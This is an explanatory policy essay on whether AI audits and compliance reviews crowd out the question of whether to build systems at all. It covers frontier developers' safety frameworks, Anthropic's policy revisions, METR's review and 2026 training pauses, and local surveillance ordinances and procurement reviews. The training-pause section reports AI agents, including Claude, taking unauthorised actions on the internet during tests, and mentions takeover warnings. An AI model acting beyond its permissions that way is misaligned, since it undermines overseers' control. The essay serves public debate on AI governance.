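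A fourth group could receive checklists that someone else had already completed. These teams would spend no time on paperwork, so if they also refused fewer unfit proposals, the cause would be reassurance. If only the teams that filled in their own checklists did so, the likelier cause would be lost time. The remedies differ, because a company can give a busy team more hours, but more hours will not help people who think a completed checklist has settled whether to build the system.

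Laboratory teams would still find refusal too easy, because they have no launch date, no colleagues who have spent a year on the project and no manager waiting for an answer. Researchers could imitate some of these pressures by having some teams build a prototype first, or by paying a bonus for each approved product. Real teams' lack of authority is harder to imitate. Most of the professionals in Jung and colleagues' workshops said they did not normally help decide which new products to make, and the few who did said board members or investors often overrode them.

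A large company could run a more realistic version by randomly choosing whether to review each proposal's merits before or after the compliance work, with the review deciding whether to build the system. A year later, it would count how many proposals it had dropped from each group. The decisions would involve real budgets and deadlines, but the company would have to be willing to publish the proposals it had refused.

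## Audits and the decision to train frontier AI models

Outside review and open argument about whether to build frontier models have both increased at the companies that build them. In 2026 six technology companies agreed to hire outside auditors, and Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits of large developers. That year, some employees at two leading developers concluded that training should stop. This is some evidence against the claim that audits crowd out the question of whether to build, although rapid progress in AI could have caused both trends.

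A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Most training is pretraining, which uses huge amounts of text and other data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. A model can do harm before its release, because a thief can copy the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can act on its own during tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that AI agents in testing environments had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. A rule that only blocks release comes too late to prevent such harms, so it matters whether a framework or law can stop training.

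### How a safety framework works

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle the most severe risks. The usual method has four steps:

1. The developer defines capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models to find out whether any has crossed a threshold.
3. It matches each threshold with safeguards, such as filters against misuse or stronger protection for the weights.
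4. If a model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, someone decides whether to hold back the release, halt the training or carry on.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the most detailed frameworks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and one for systems that automate research. Anthropic currently applies the last threshold to AI research, because automating that research could make all the other dangers develop very quickly.

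Anthropic considers this last threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring two normal years' gains, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

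### What happens when safeguards fall short

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier frameworks defined the safeguards each capability level would require and committed it to pausing if it did not have them. The 2024 version clearly covered training, since Anthropic summarised it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

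Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause dangerous AI development in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted, however, that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

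The current version still contains two promises to delay development, both of which depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

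Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. That situation is realistic, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but this commits it only to considering a pause.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. If they justify continuing mainly by arguing that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the risk report. About once a year, an outside firm examines whether Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic limits this review to "procedural compliance,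 not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that Anthropic complied without considering whether it should have trained a model.

Other developers have promised to stop training under some conditions. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to halt further development at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised to stop developing a model if the company could not reduce a critical risk.

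The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of the largest models a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act, which are separate from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to continue developing a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. This commitment covers training as well as release. However, the company defines "acceptable" and decides whether the risks meet that definition. The specific steps that the code lists for an unacceptable risk mostly concern the model's availability on the market, such as withholding or recalling it.

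### What the new audit duties cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The framework must explain how a developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but the statute does not mention the decision to train one.

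SB 53 could make a promise to halt training enforceable, because the state can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. The risk of a fine also gives cautious company lawyers a reason to leave such promises out. Anthropic complies with laws such as SB 53 through documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it is unclear whether California could enforce the promises in that policy.

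New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the New York law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. None of these requirements makes a company justify training a model or lets a state forbid it.

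The federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. An auditor of internal controls can check whether a company does what it says it does, but this does not settle whether the company should train a more powerful model.

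### An outside review of the research threshold

A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came much closer to the decision about training. METR used a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other confidential data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the research threshold by then.

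Anthropic had said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still thought the models had probably not crossed the threshold in July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already passed it. She works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the confidential version.

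Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions mean the public must rely on METR's judgement.

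On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told American financial regulators in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and further risk reports, which it will submit to at least one outside reviewer. It has to stop training only if one of the two conditions about competitors also applies.

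METR's work is nevertheless evidence against the crowding-out claim, because its outside assessment gave people new reasons to ask whether anyone should build the next model. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to METR's work. The prominent reactions it lists include new predictions from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until security and alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) were much better.

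Anthropic's February policy revision suggests the opposite. It removed the company's commitment to pause and introduced public roadmaps and regular risk reports, so a critic could reasonably say that documents had replaced a stopping rule. But Anthropic blamed competition and weak regulation for the removal, and there is no sign that writing reports caused it. The company might have dropped the commitment even if it had published nothing in its place.

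### People who want the companies to stop

The broadest challenge is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. They would lift it only when there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. Audits might contribute to the scientific consensus, but they cannot give the public's consent. The statement therefore concerns who may decide to build superintelligence as well as whether it is safe.

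In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The organisers also cited the removal of the pause commitments. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. A signature is therefore evidence of distrust in Anthropic, but not necessarily of a wish to halt training.

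Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios. The article reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

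These accounts show that the people closest to the models are discussing whether to build them, in companies that already have frameworks, tests and outside reviewers. The accounts do not show what share of employees hold each view. The problem is that nobody has to act on the employees' conclusions, as was also the case for the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed.

### What has stopped a model so far

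Several frontier projects stopped or slowed down in 2026:

| When | What stopped | Reason | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | Export controls | US Commerce Department |
| Announced by early September | Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by AI agents | The companies |
| Announced on 30 November | General release of new frontier models from Anthropic | Need for better misuse filters | Anthropic |
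| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | Anthropic |

The June case was the only one in which an outsider forced a halt. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw the models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Earlier that month, a presidential order had set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the result still works like a licensing system.

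The withdrawal did not result from an audit, and no published test explains it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that in early November officials were still withholding details of how the framework operates. The episode shows that a government can quickly take a frontier model off the market. But it concerned access to finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train new ones.

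The September pauses did affect training, and harmful behaviour caused them. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. A test that revealed the danger beforehand would have been a better reason to stop than an incident.

### The six-week delay

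Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best example of a developer postponing a model before anything went wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had decided its alignment and security were not yet good enough for its next generation of models. The company therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect the weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. METR's review appeared the month the delay began and may have had some influence, but he attributes the delay to the company's own higher standard.

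The delay set Anthropic back against competitors that were only a few months ahead or behind. It also went further than some readers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's October stock market filing that it would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modelled how long each of Anthropic's measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone them by only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

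Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up while AI research was becoming automated, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

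All of these forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the measures Anthropic has adopted would gain a small fraction of the time Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock quote his hope that slowing down could give "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that slowing down is the wrong response. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows slightly when he should stop.

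### The developers' replies

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", because developers' choices affect the size of the risk. He does not claim that audits make it unnecessary to ask whether to build. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because not building would deprive people of great benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

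Much of the developers' case depends on what rivals would do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. A hypothetical example shows when this would be right. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer stops, the figure falls to 7.8%. But if losing that developer's safety research and example raises the risk from each of the other four to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%, and the developer has given up its business without making anyone safer.

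So the argument depends on how much a careful company reduces its rivals' risks, which is very hard to measure. Amodei's evidence is that competitors become interested in Anthropic's safety practices after job candidates tell them those practices won the candidates over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but replies that a company near the front also pushes its rivals to go faster. In the example, that pressure would make the other four developers more dangerous. All five developers could also make the same argument, each blaming the others, and the total risk would remain at 9.6%.

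Having rivals is a better argument for a joint halt than for carrying on. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. In July the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Amodei would reply that the United States can't rely on authoritarian governments to cooperate, though he also supports coordination with China.

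Anthropic's second argument for continuing is that developers who pause would lose the ability to do safety research. Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers who study only weak ones could miss them. But Anthropic itself postponed a new model to gain time for work on alignment and security, which weakens this argument. Developers could also keep studying the strong models they have already trained, so the argument supports access to advanced models more than training the next one immediately.

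Defenders of safety frameworks can say that a threshold is a conditional decision, made in advance, not to build. That describes Anthropic's policy before February 2026 well, but it fits the current policy less well, since the company can meet the research threshold and continue training. The company also writes the threshold and can change it. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept the overall pace of progress constant. It explained that it wanted to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, which had proved difficult to define. The new definition may well be better, but a promise to stop is weaker when the company can revise its conditions as it approaches them.

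### Who has to answer

Many people ask whether developers should train more powerful frontier models, so the claim that this question is omitted is mostly wrong about the public debate and only partly right about the companies' frameworks. Anthropic has committed to explaining in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. But it publishes these reports every three to six months and bases them on models it has already deployed, so the explanation can come long after the decision to train. Outside reviewers can disagree publicly but cannot overrule the company.

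Nobody outside the companies can require them to make a satisfactory case for building a model before they start training it. Amodei wants a law that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a frontier model, and would let the government block training that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports both ideas. He expects bitter disputes over what counts as unacceptable, given the poor state of the science, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. His group would also limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials could enforce that limit without first agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is.

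Until a legislature adopts something like this, the companies can set their own terms. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It also expects to begin the delayed pretraining in January, and its policy leaves that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

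## Reviews that begin with whether to build

Frontier developers decide for themselves whether to train a model. For smaller systems, some organisations have moved the review earlier, before anyone signs a contract or releases money. Public agencies, a university and more than 20 American cities and counties have designed or adopted such reviews.

### Discussion inside an organisation

The Situate AI Guidebook helps public agencies discuss whether to develop or use a proposed AI tool. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed it with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Each participant suggested questions that an agency should settle before committing to a tool, and only then saw earlier participants' suggestions.

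Of the guidebook's 132 questions, 52 concern the tool's goals and intended use, 38 its social and legal effects, 18 its data and modelling, and 24 how the agency would manage it. One question is what evidence there is that the problem exists and that technology could solve it. Another, which no accuracy test can answer, is what problems the tool would create elsewhere if it worked perfectly.

The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and invites staff to a workshop. Afterwards the facilitator writes a report with the group's recommendation, its reasons, any remaining tasks and the main counter-arguments. The agency then publishes the report and asks for comments. Kawakami and colleagues at first required everyone to agree before the project could move forward, but participants thought this impractical. Removing that rule keeps one stubborn person from blocking a tool, but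 it lets a group recommend one over serious objections.

The participants' stories suggest why an early discussion would help. In one agency, leaders asked developers for a model that would find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. A developer thought the leaders saw it as "this cool thing we could do", although it would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate. Another participant said their agency had worked hard to make an algorithm fair, and wondered whether it should have been discussing harder questions about the algorithm's purpose. This is close to a first-hand account of crowding out, though the participant admitted that others might be having those discussions without them.

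The four agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, but Kawakami and colleagues reported no trial. In October 2025 the project's website, *Situate AI Guidebook*, still described version 1 as a work in progress. Agency leaders also do not have to follow a workshop's recommendation. In an earlier position paper, *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (2023), the same researchers asked whether regulation might be necessary to give such discussions "sufficient teeth".

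MIT GOV/LAB's *Don't Build It* is much blunter. Luke Jordan wrote it in 2021 after four years of building Grassroot, a South African platform for civic action. It covers software that helps people deal with government, not AI in particular. He thinks bad software survives because a team can finish a useless app, quote a misleading number to its donors and suffer no consequences.

Jordan wants teams to find out whether people are already trying to do what the technology would help them do. If so, the team has to learn why they are failing and whether software would change that. If not, the team needs a reason to think an app would make people start. For example, residents may already be reporting power cuts to officials who ignore them. A reporting app would not give the residents more influence, and could let the officials pretend to be doing something.

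The same team asks the questions, answers them and decides what to do. Jordan admits that "it is easy to fake answers" and expects most teams to do so. His guide is based on experience, not a trial, so it offers good questions but little evidence that asking them stops bad projects.

### Review as a condition of funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has more leverage because researchers cannot receive certain grants until they complete it. Institutional review boards at American universities protect the people who take part in a study, but under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what the study discovers. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the new process as a way to fill that gap.

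Applicants submit a statement of their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. The funder first selects proposals on merit. At least two academics from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel can approve a project, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding it. The funder makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team planned to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present.

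A run of 41 approvals does not prove that the panel would approve every proposal, because a panel that rejected 7% of proposals on average would still approve 41 in a row about one time in 20. Applicants also knew about the review in advance, so some may have held back their riskiest ideas. Of the lead researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, though a third of those invited did not answer.

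Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of research funding by November 2024. If no feasible precaution is enough, the panel tells the funder that the risks outweigh the benefits. Stanford HAI did not report how often the panel had done so. Its call for *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) still listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

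The review happens early, but it mostly concerns how to do a project. Bernstein and colleagues say its goal is to help researchers find precautions rather than filter out every project with some risk. Some risks are difficult to handle this way. One team planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, then realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team promised to monitor the software's use, and the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel, which began developing its own framework for misuse. This was a serious response, but its aim was to find a safer way to continue the project.

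### Councils that vote before the police buy

Since 2016 American campaigners have promoted local laws that require elected representatives' approval for surveillance technology. Much of this technology, such as face recognition, relies on AI. Many of these laws are based on the American Civil Liberties Union's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024), where CCOPS stands for Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Under the bill, a city council must hear from the public and vote before a department funds, acquires or uses the technology.

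Some cities have adapted this kind of review to surveillance technology. Boston police also need the council's approval to use old equipment in a new way, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Boston passes law requiring community control of police surveillance*. San Diego's ordinance resembles Oakland's, with a privacy board that advises the council, and requires councillors to consider alternatives, according to Cities Today's *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*. These laws therefore cover alternatives and specify who may decide, whereas most AI assessments leave the decision to the organisation that wants the system.

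Not every council has that power. New York City's can require the police to report their tools but cannot reject the tools, according to Lawfare. Mayors have also resisted giving councils this power. Lawfare reports that the St. Louis mayor's office answered a proposed ordinance with its own executive order and said that responsibility should rest "firmly on the Mayor". The mayor also has a public mandate, so the dispute was partly about which elected officials should decide.

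Evidence about refusals consists mostly of individual cases, so nobody can yet give a reliable refusal rate. In *Statement by Nicole A. Ozer*, issued when Oakland passed its ordinance in 2018, the ACLU of California's technology director said that Alameda, San Pablo and Culver City had refused contracts for licence plate readers. None of the three appears in Lawfare's later list of places with an ordinance, so a council can evidently refuse a contract without an ordinance, provided it hears about the contract in time.

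Councils also overrule their advisers. In 2023, San Diego's privacy board recommended against a police plan to put cameras and licence plate readers on streetlights, and the council approved it anyway. The board had no veto, but its advice informed councillors of the objections before they voted.

*New CCOPS on the Beat*, an early assessment by DeGroff and Fox Cahn (2021), found that the laws appeared to be giving the public more insight into surveillance. But compliance has been patchy. San Francisco's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) found that 31 technologies that predated the law still had no approved use policy, and that no city body was responsible for monitoring compliance. *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide by the campaign group Restore the Fourth, says the city's police got around the law by working with private partners.

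### Bans and their reversals

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Boston and others followed, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses that serve the public. A ban spares officials from reviewing each purchase, but elected bodies can reverse it. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020, and in 2022 it allowed police to use it again to investigate violent crimes.

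Virginia's reversal is especially relevant to the dispute over compliance because it partly turned a rule about whether local police could use face recognition into a rule about accuracy. In 2021 the state barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission. A year later the legislature gave permission, on conditions that included a score of at least 98% in a federal accuracy test.

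These reversals do not show that the accuracy test made legislators lose interest in a ban. Crime had become a more prominent political issue, and police wanted the technology. Voters can change their minds too. In March 2024, San Franciscans approved a ballot measure that lets police use some new surveillance tools for a year before seeking approval.

### Citizens' assemblies and proposed designs

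In a citizens' assembly, a varied group of residents, usually chosen by lottery, hear evidence, question experts and agree on recommendations. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, ran a similar exercise on face recognition and other biometric technology with 50 members of the public. The participants wanted stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards, but the government was free to ignore their advice.

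The organiser's instructions to participants matter as much as how they are selected. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 publications about public participation in AI design and interviewed 12 of their authors. Several interviewees from the public sector said that legislation already required an AI risk tool, so participants could discuss how to use it but not whether to use it. Project owners also usually decided who took part and whether the group had to reach agreement.

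Two recent proposals try to fix these problems, though neither has been tested as a way to decide whether to adopt AI. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) suggests a process for policymakers deciding whether and how to respond to an AI system. They would agree on a mandate and choose participants, then keep a log of the arguments and make a decision they are accountable for. Fourie thinks current regulation focuses too much on risk, so participants would start from what a system might enable people to do.

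*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes that residents help define a problem before a city commissions any AI. Standing groups called deliberative cells would oversee the system, and the city would have to recommission it periodically. In part of his research in Montréal, residents discussed and rated images of streets. Discussion brought their ratings closer on some criteria, but disagreements remained, and Mushkani thinks a city should record these rather than average them out. People who disagree about whether a street is welcoming will probably disagree at least as much about whether software should judge it.

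### Procurement gates and sunset clauses

A procurement gate is a point in the buying process that a project must pass before the next payment or contract. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *ODI Innovation Playbook* (2025) has state departments write a problem statement, check whether they have suitable data and test a small version before they contract for a generative AI system. The test uses only public data, which protects residents but may not show how the system would handle real case files. The data check can lead a department to change its problem statement. That is sensible if the original statement was vague, but staff could also choose a problem that AI can solve over one that matters more.

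Funders can set up a similar review. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024), a guide to evaluating early proposals for health and social services, puts a proposal's value ahead of its technical feasibility. The centre used it to evaluate applications in a 2024 open call.

A sunset clause ends a permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it, which makes it stronger than a regular review, where the system continues unless someone intervenes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation recommends that councils review each approval every year and decide whether to withdraw it. A city with 31 approved technologies would have to complete one review about every 12 days.

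A sunset clause can also end a restriction. California barred police from using face recognition with body cameras for three years from January 2020, and the ban lapsed when legislators did not renew it. The people who draft a sunset clause therefore decide whether a system's supporters or its opponents must win the next vote.

### One proposal from start to finish

An invented case shows how these pieces could fit together. A city housing department receives 20,000 repair requests a year, 1,000 of them about dangerous faults such as gas leaks. A vendor offers a model that ranks the requests by urgency.

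The department states the problem as "tenants with dangerous faults wait nine days for a repair." If it had described the problem as a lack of automated ranking, only the vendor's product could have solved it. Staff also look for the cause and find that they book repairs in the order requests arrive.

**List the alternatives.** Staff estimate the effect and cost of each option, including doing nothing.

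| Option | Average wait for dangerous faults | Extra yearly cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 days | 0 |
| Ask tenants five yes-or-no safety questions | 3 days | 20,000 |
| Hire two more repair workers | 6 days | 110,000 |
| Buy the model | 2 days | 90,000 |

The model saves 7,000 days of waiting a year compared with doing nothing, at about 13 euros per day saved. It saves only 1,000 more days than the safety questions do and costs another 70,000 euros, or 70 euros for each extra day. That could still be worthwhile when the fault is a gas leak, but the department would not have noticed the higher cost of those extra days if it had compared the model only with doing nothing.

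Before signing anything, the department decides that it will end a six-month trial if the model misses more than 2% of dangerous faults or if the vendor withholds error rates for tenants who write in a second language. The contract lets it leave without a penalty. If staff chose the limit after the trial, they might persuade themselves that 4% was good enough.

**The department hears from the people affected.** It pays tenants for their time and lets repair workers meet separately first, as some frontline workers in the guidebook study preferred. Some tenants may say they stopped reporting faults because nobody came to fix them. Those faults would be missing from the vendor's data, so the department might have to rewrite its problem statement.

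An elected housing committee votes and publishes its reasons, including the best argument against its choice. If it chooses the safety questions, there will be a public record of an AI system that the city decided not to buy, which researchers usually lack.

**The committee sets a date to reconsider its decision.** If it buys the model, permission to use it ends after two years unless the committee renews it. The department keeps the safety questions ready to use until then, because the committee could not realistically refuse renewal if it had no other way to sort requests. A rejection also gets a date, since the model may become cheaper or better.

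### How a review becomes a checklist

A department could complete all six steps and still have chosen the vendor beforehand. Each form of review has its own weak point.

| Review | Who can refuse | How it could become a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Situate AI Guidebook | Agency leaders | The facilitator selects easy questions for a tool the leaders have promised |
| "Don't Build It" | The team | The team invents its answers |
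| Ethics and Society Review | The funder | Applicants copy precautions that satisfied earlier panels |
| Surveillance ordinance | The council | Councillors approve many technologies at one meeting |
| Ban | The legislature | Exceptions depend on a test score |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually the government that convened it | The organiser asks only how to use the system |
| Procurement gate | Purchasing or budget officials | Staff write the problem to fit a product |
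| Sunset clause | Whoever must renew | Officials renew because they have kept no alternative |

A high approval rate is a warning sign, but its meaning depends on what happened before the vote. Suppose two cities each approve 98 of 100 proposals. In one, departments had withdrawn 30 other proposals after hearing objections and revised 40 of the 100 before the vote. In the other, nobody withdrew or changed anything. Only the second city's review looks like a rubber stamp, though the approval rates are the same. Cities could publish withdrawals and revisions along with final votes.

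### When a review blocks a useful system

A review can also give too much influence to the people who attend. Suppose the housing department has 10,000 tenants, of whom 400 strongly oppose the model. If 10% of the opponents and 0.5% of the others attend a meeting, the audience will be 40 opponents and 48 other tenants. Opponents would make up 45% of the audience but only 4% of tenants. The tenants whose gas leaks the model would catch are unlikely to attend because they do not know that it would help them.

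Choosing participants by lottery reduces this problem, though people can decline the invitation. One frontline worker in the guidebook study wanted attendance to be compulsory for staff, partly because volunteers would be self-selected. A headcount should not settle the matter anyway, because the 400 opponents might be the tenants whose requests the model would misread.

Broad rules can block harmless technology too. San Francisco had to amend its face recognition ban within months because the original wording covered city employees' iPhones, which unlock by face recognition. Reviewing every device equally also takes time that a council could spend on the dangerous ones. The City of San Francisco, comparing the two systems, noted that San José instead does more outreach, review and monitoring when the privacy risks are higher. The housing committee could limit the damage from mistakenly refusing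 the repair model by publishing an estimate of how many days tenants with dangerous faults would wait without it.

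## How other fields decide whether to proceed

Most reviews designed for AI are too new to show how often they stop a project. Governments have reviewed construction projects and medicines in advance for more than half a century, and biologists have twice tried to prevent a whole line of research. These cases are the best available evidence on whether people keep asking if they should proceed once the question becomes routine.

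### Comparing a project with doing nothing

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of an action before committing to it. The duty also covers private projects that need federal land, money or a permit. If an action is likely to have significant effects, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement. If significant effects are unlikely or uncertain, it writes a shorter assessment. Many types of minor action are exempt from both.

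An environmental impact statement must compare the proposal with alternatives, including taking no action (Masinter, 2020, *The National Environmental Policy Act*). If a company wants to dam a river on federal land, for example, the agency must describe the river's future with and without the dam. The EU AI Act's fundamental rights assessment has no equivalent requirement.

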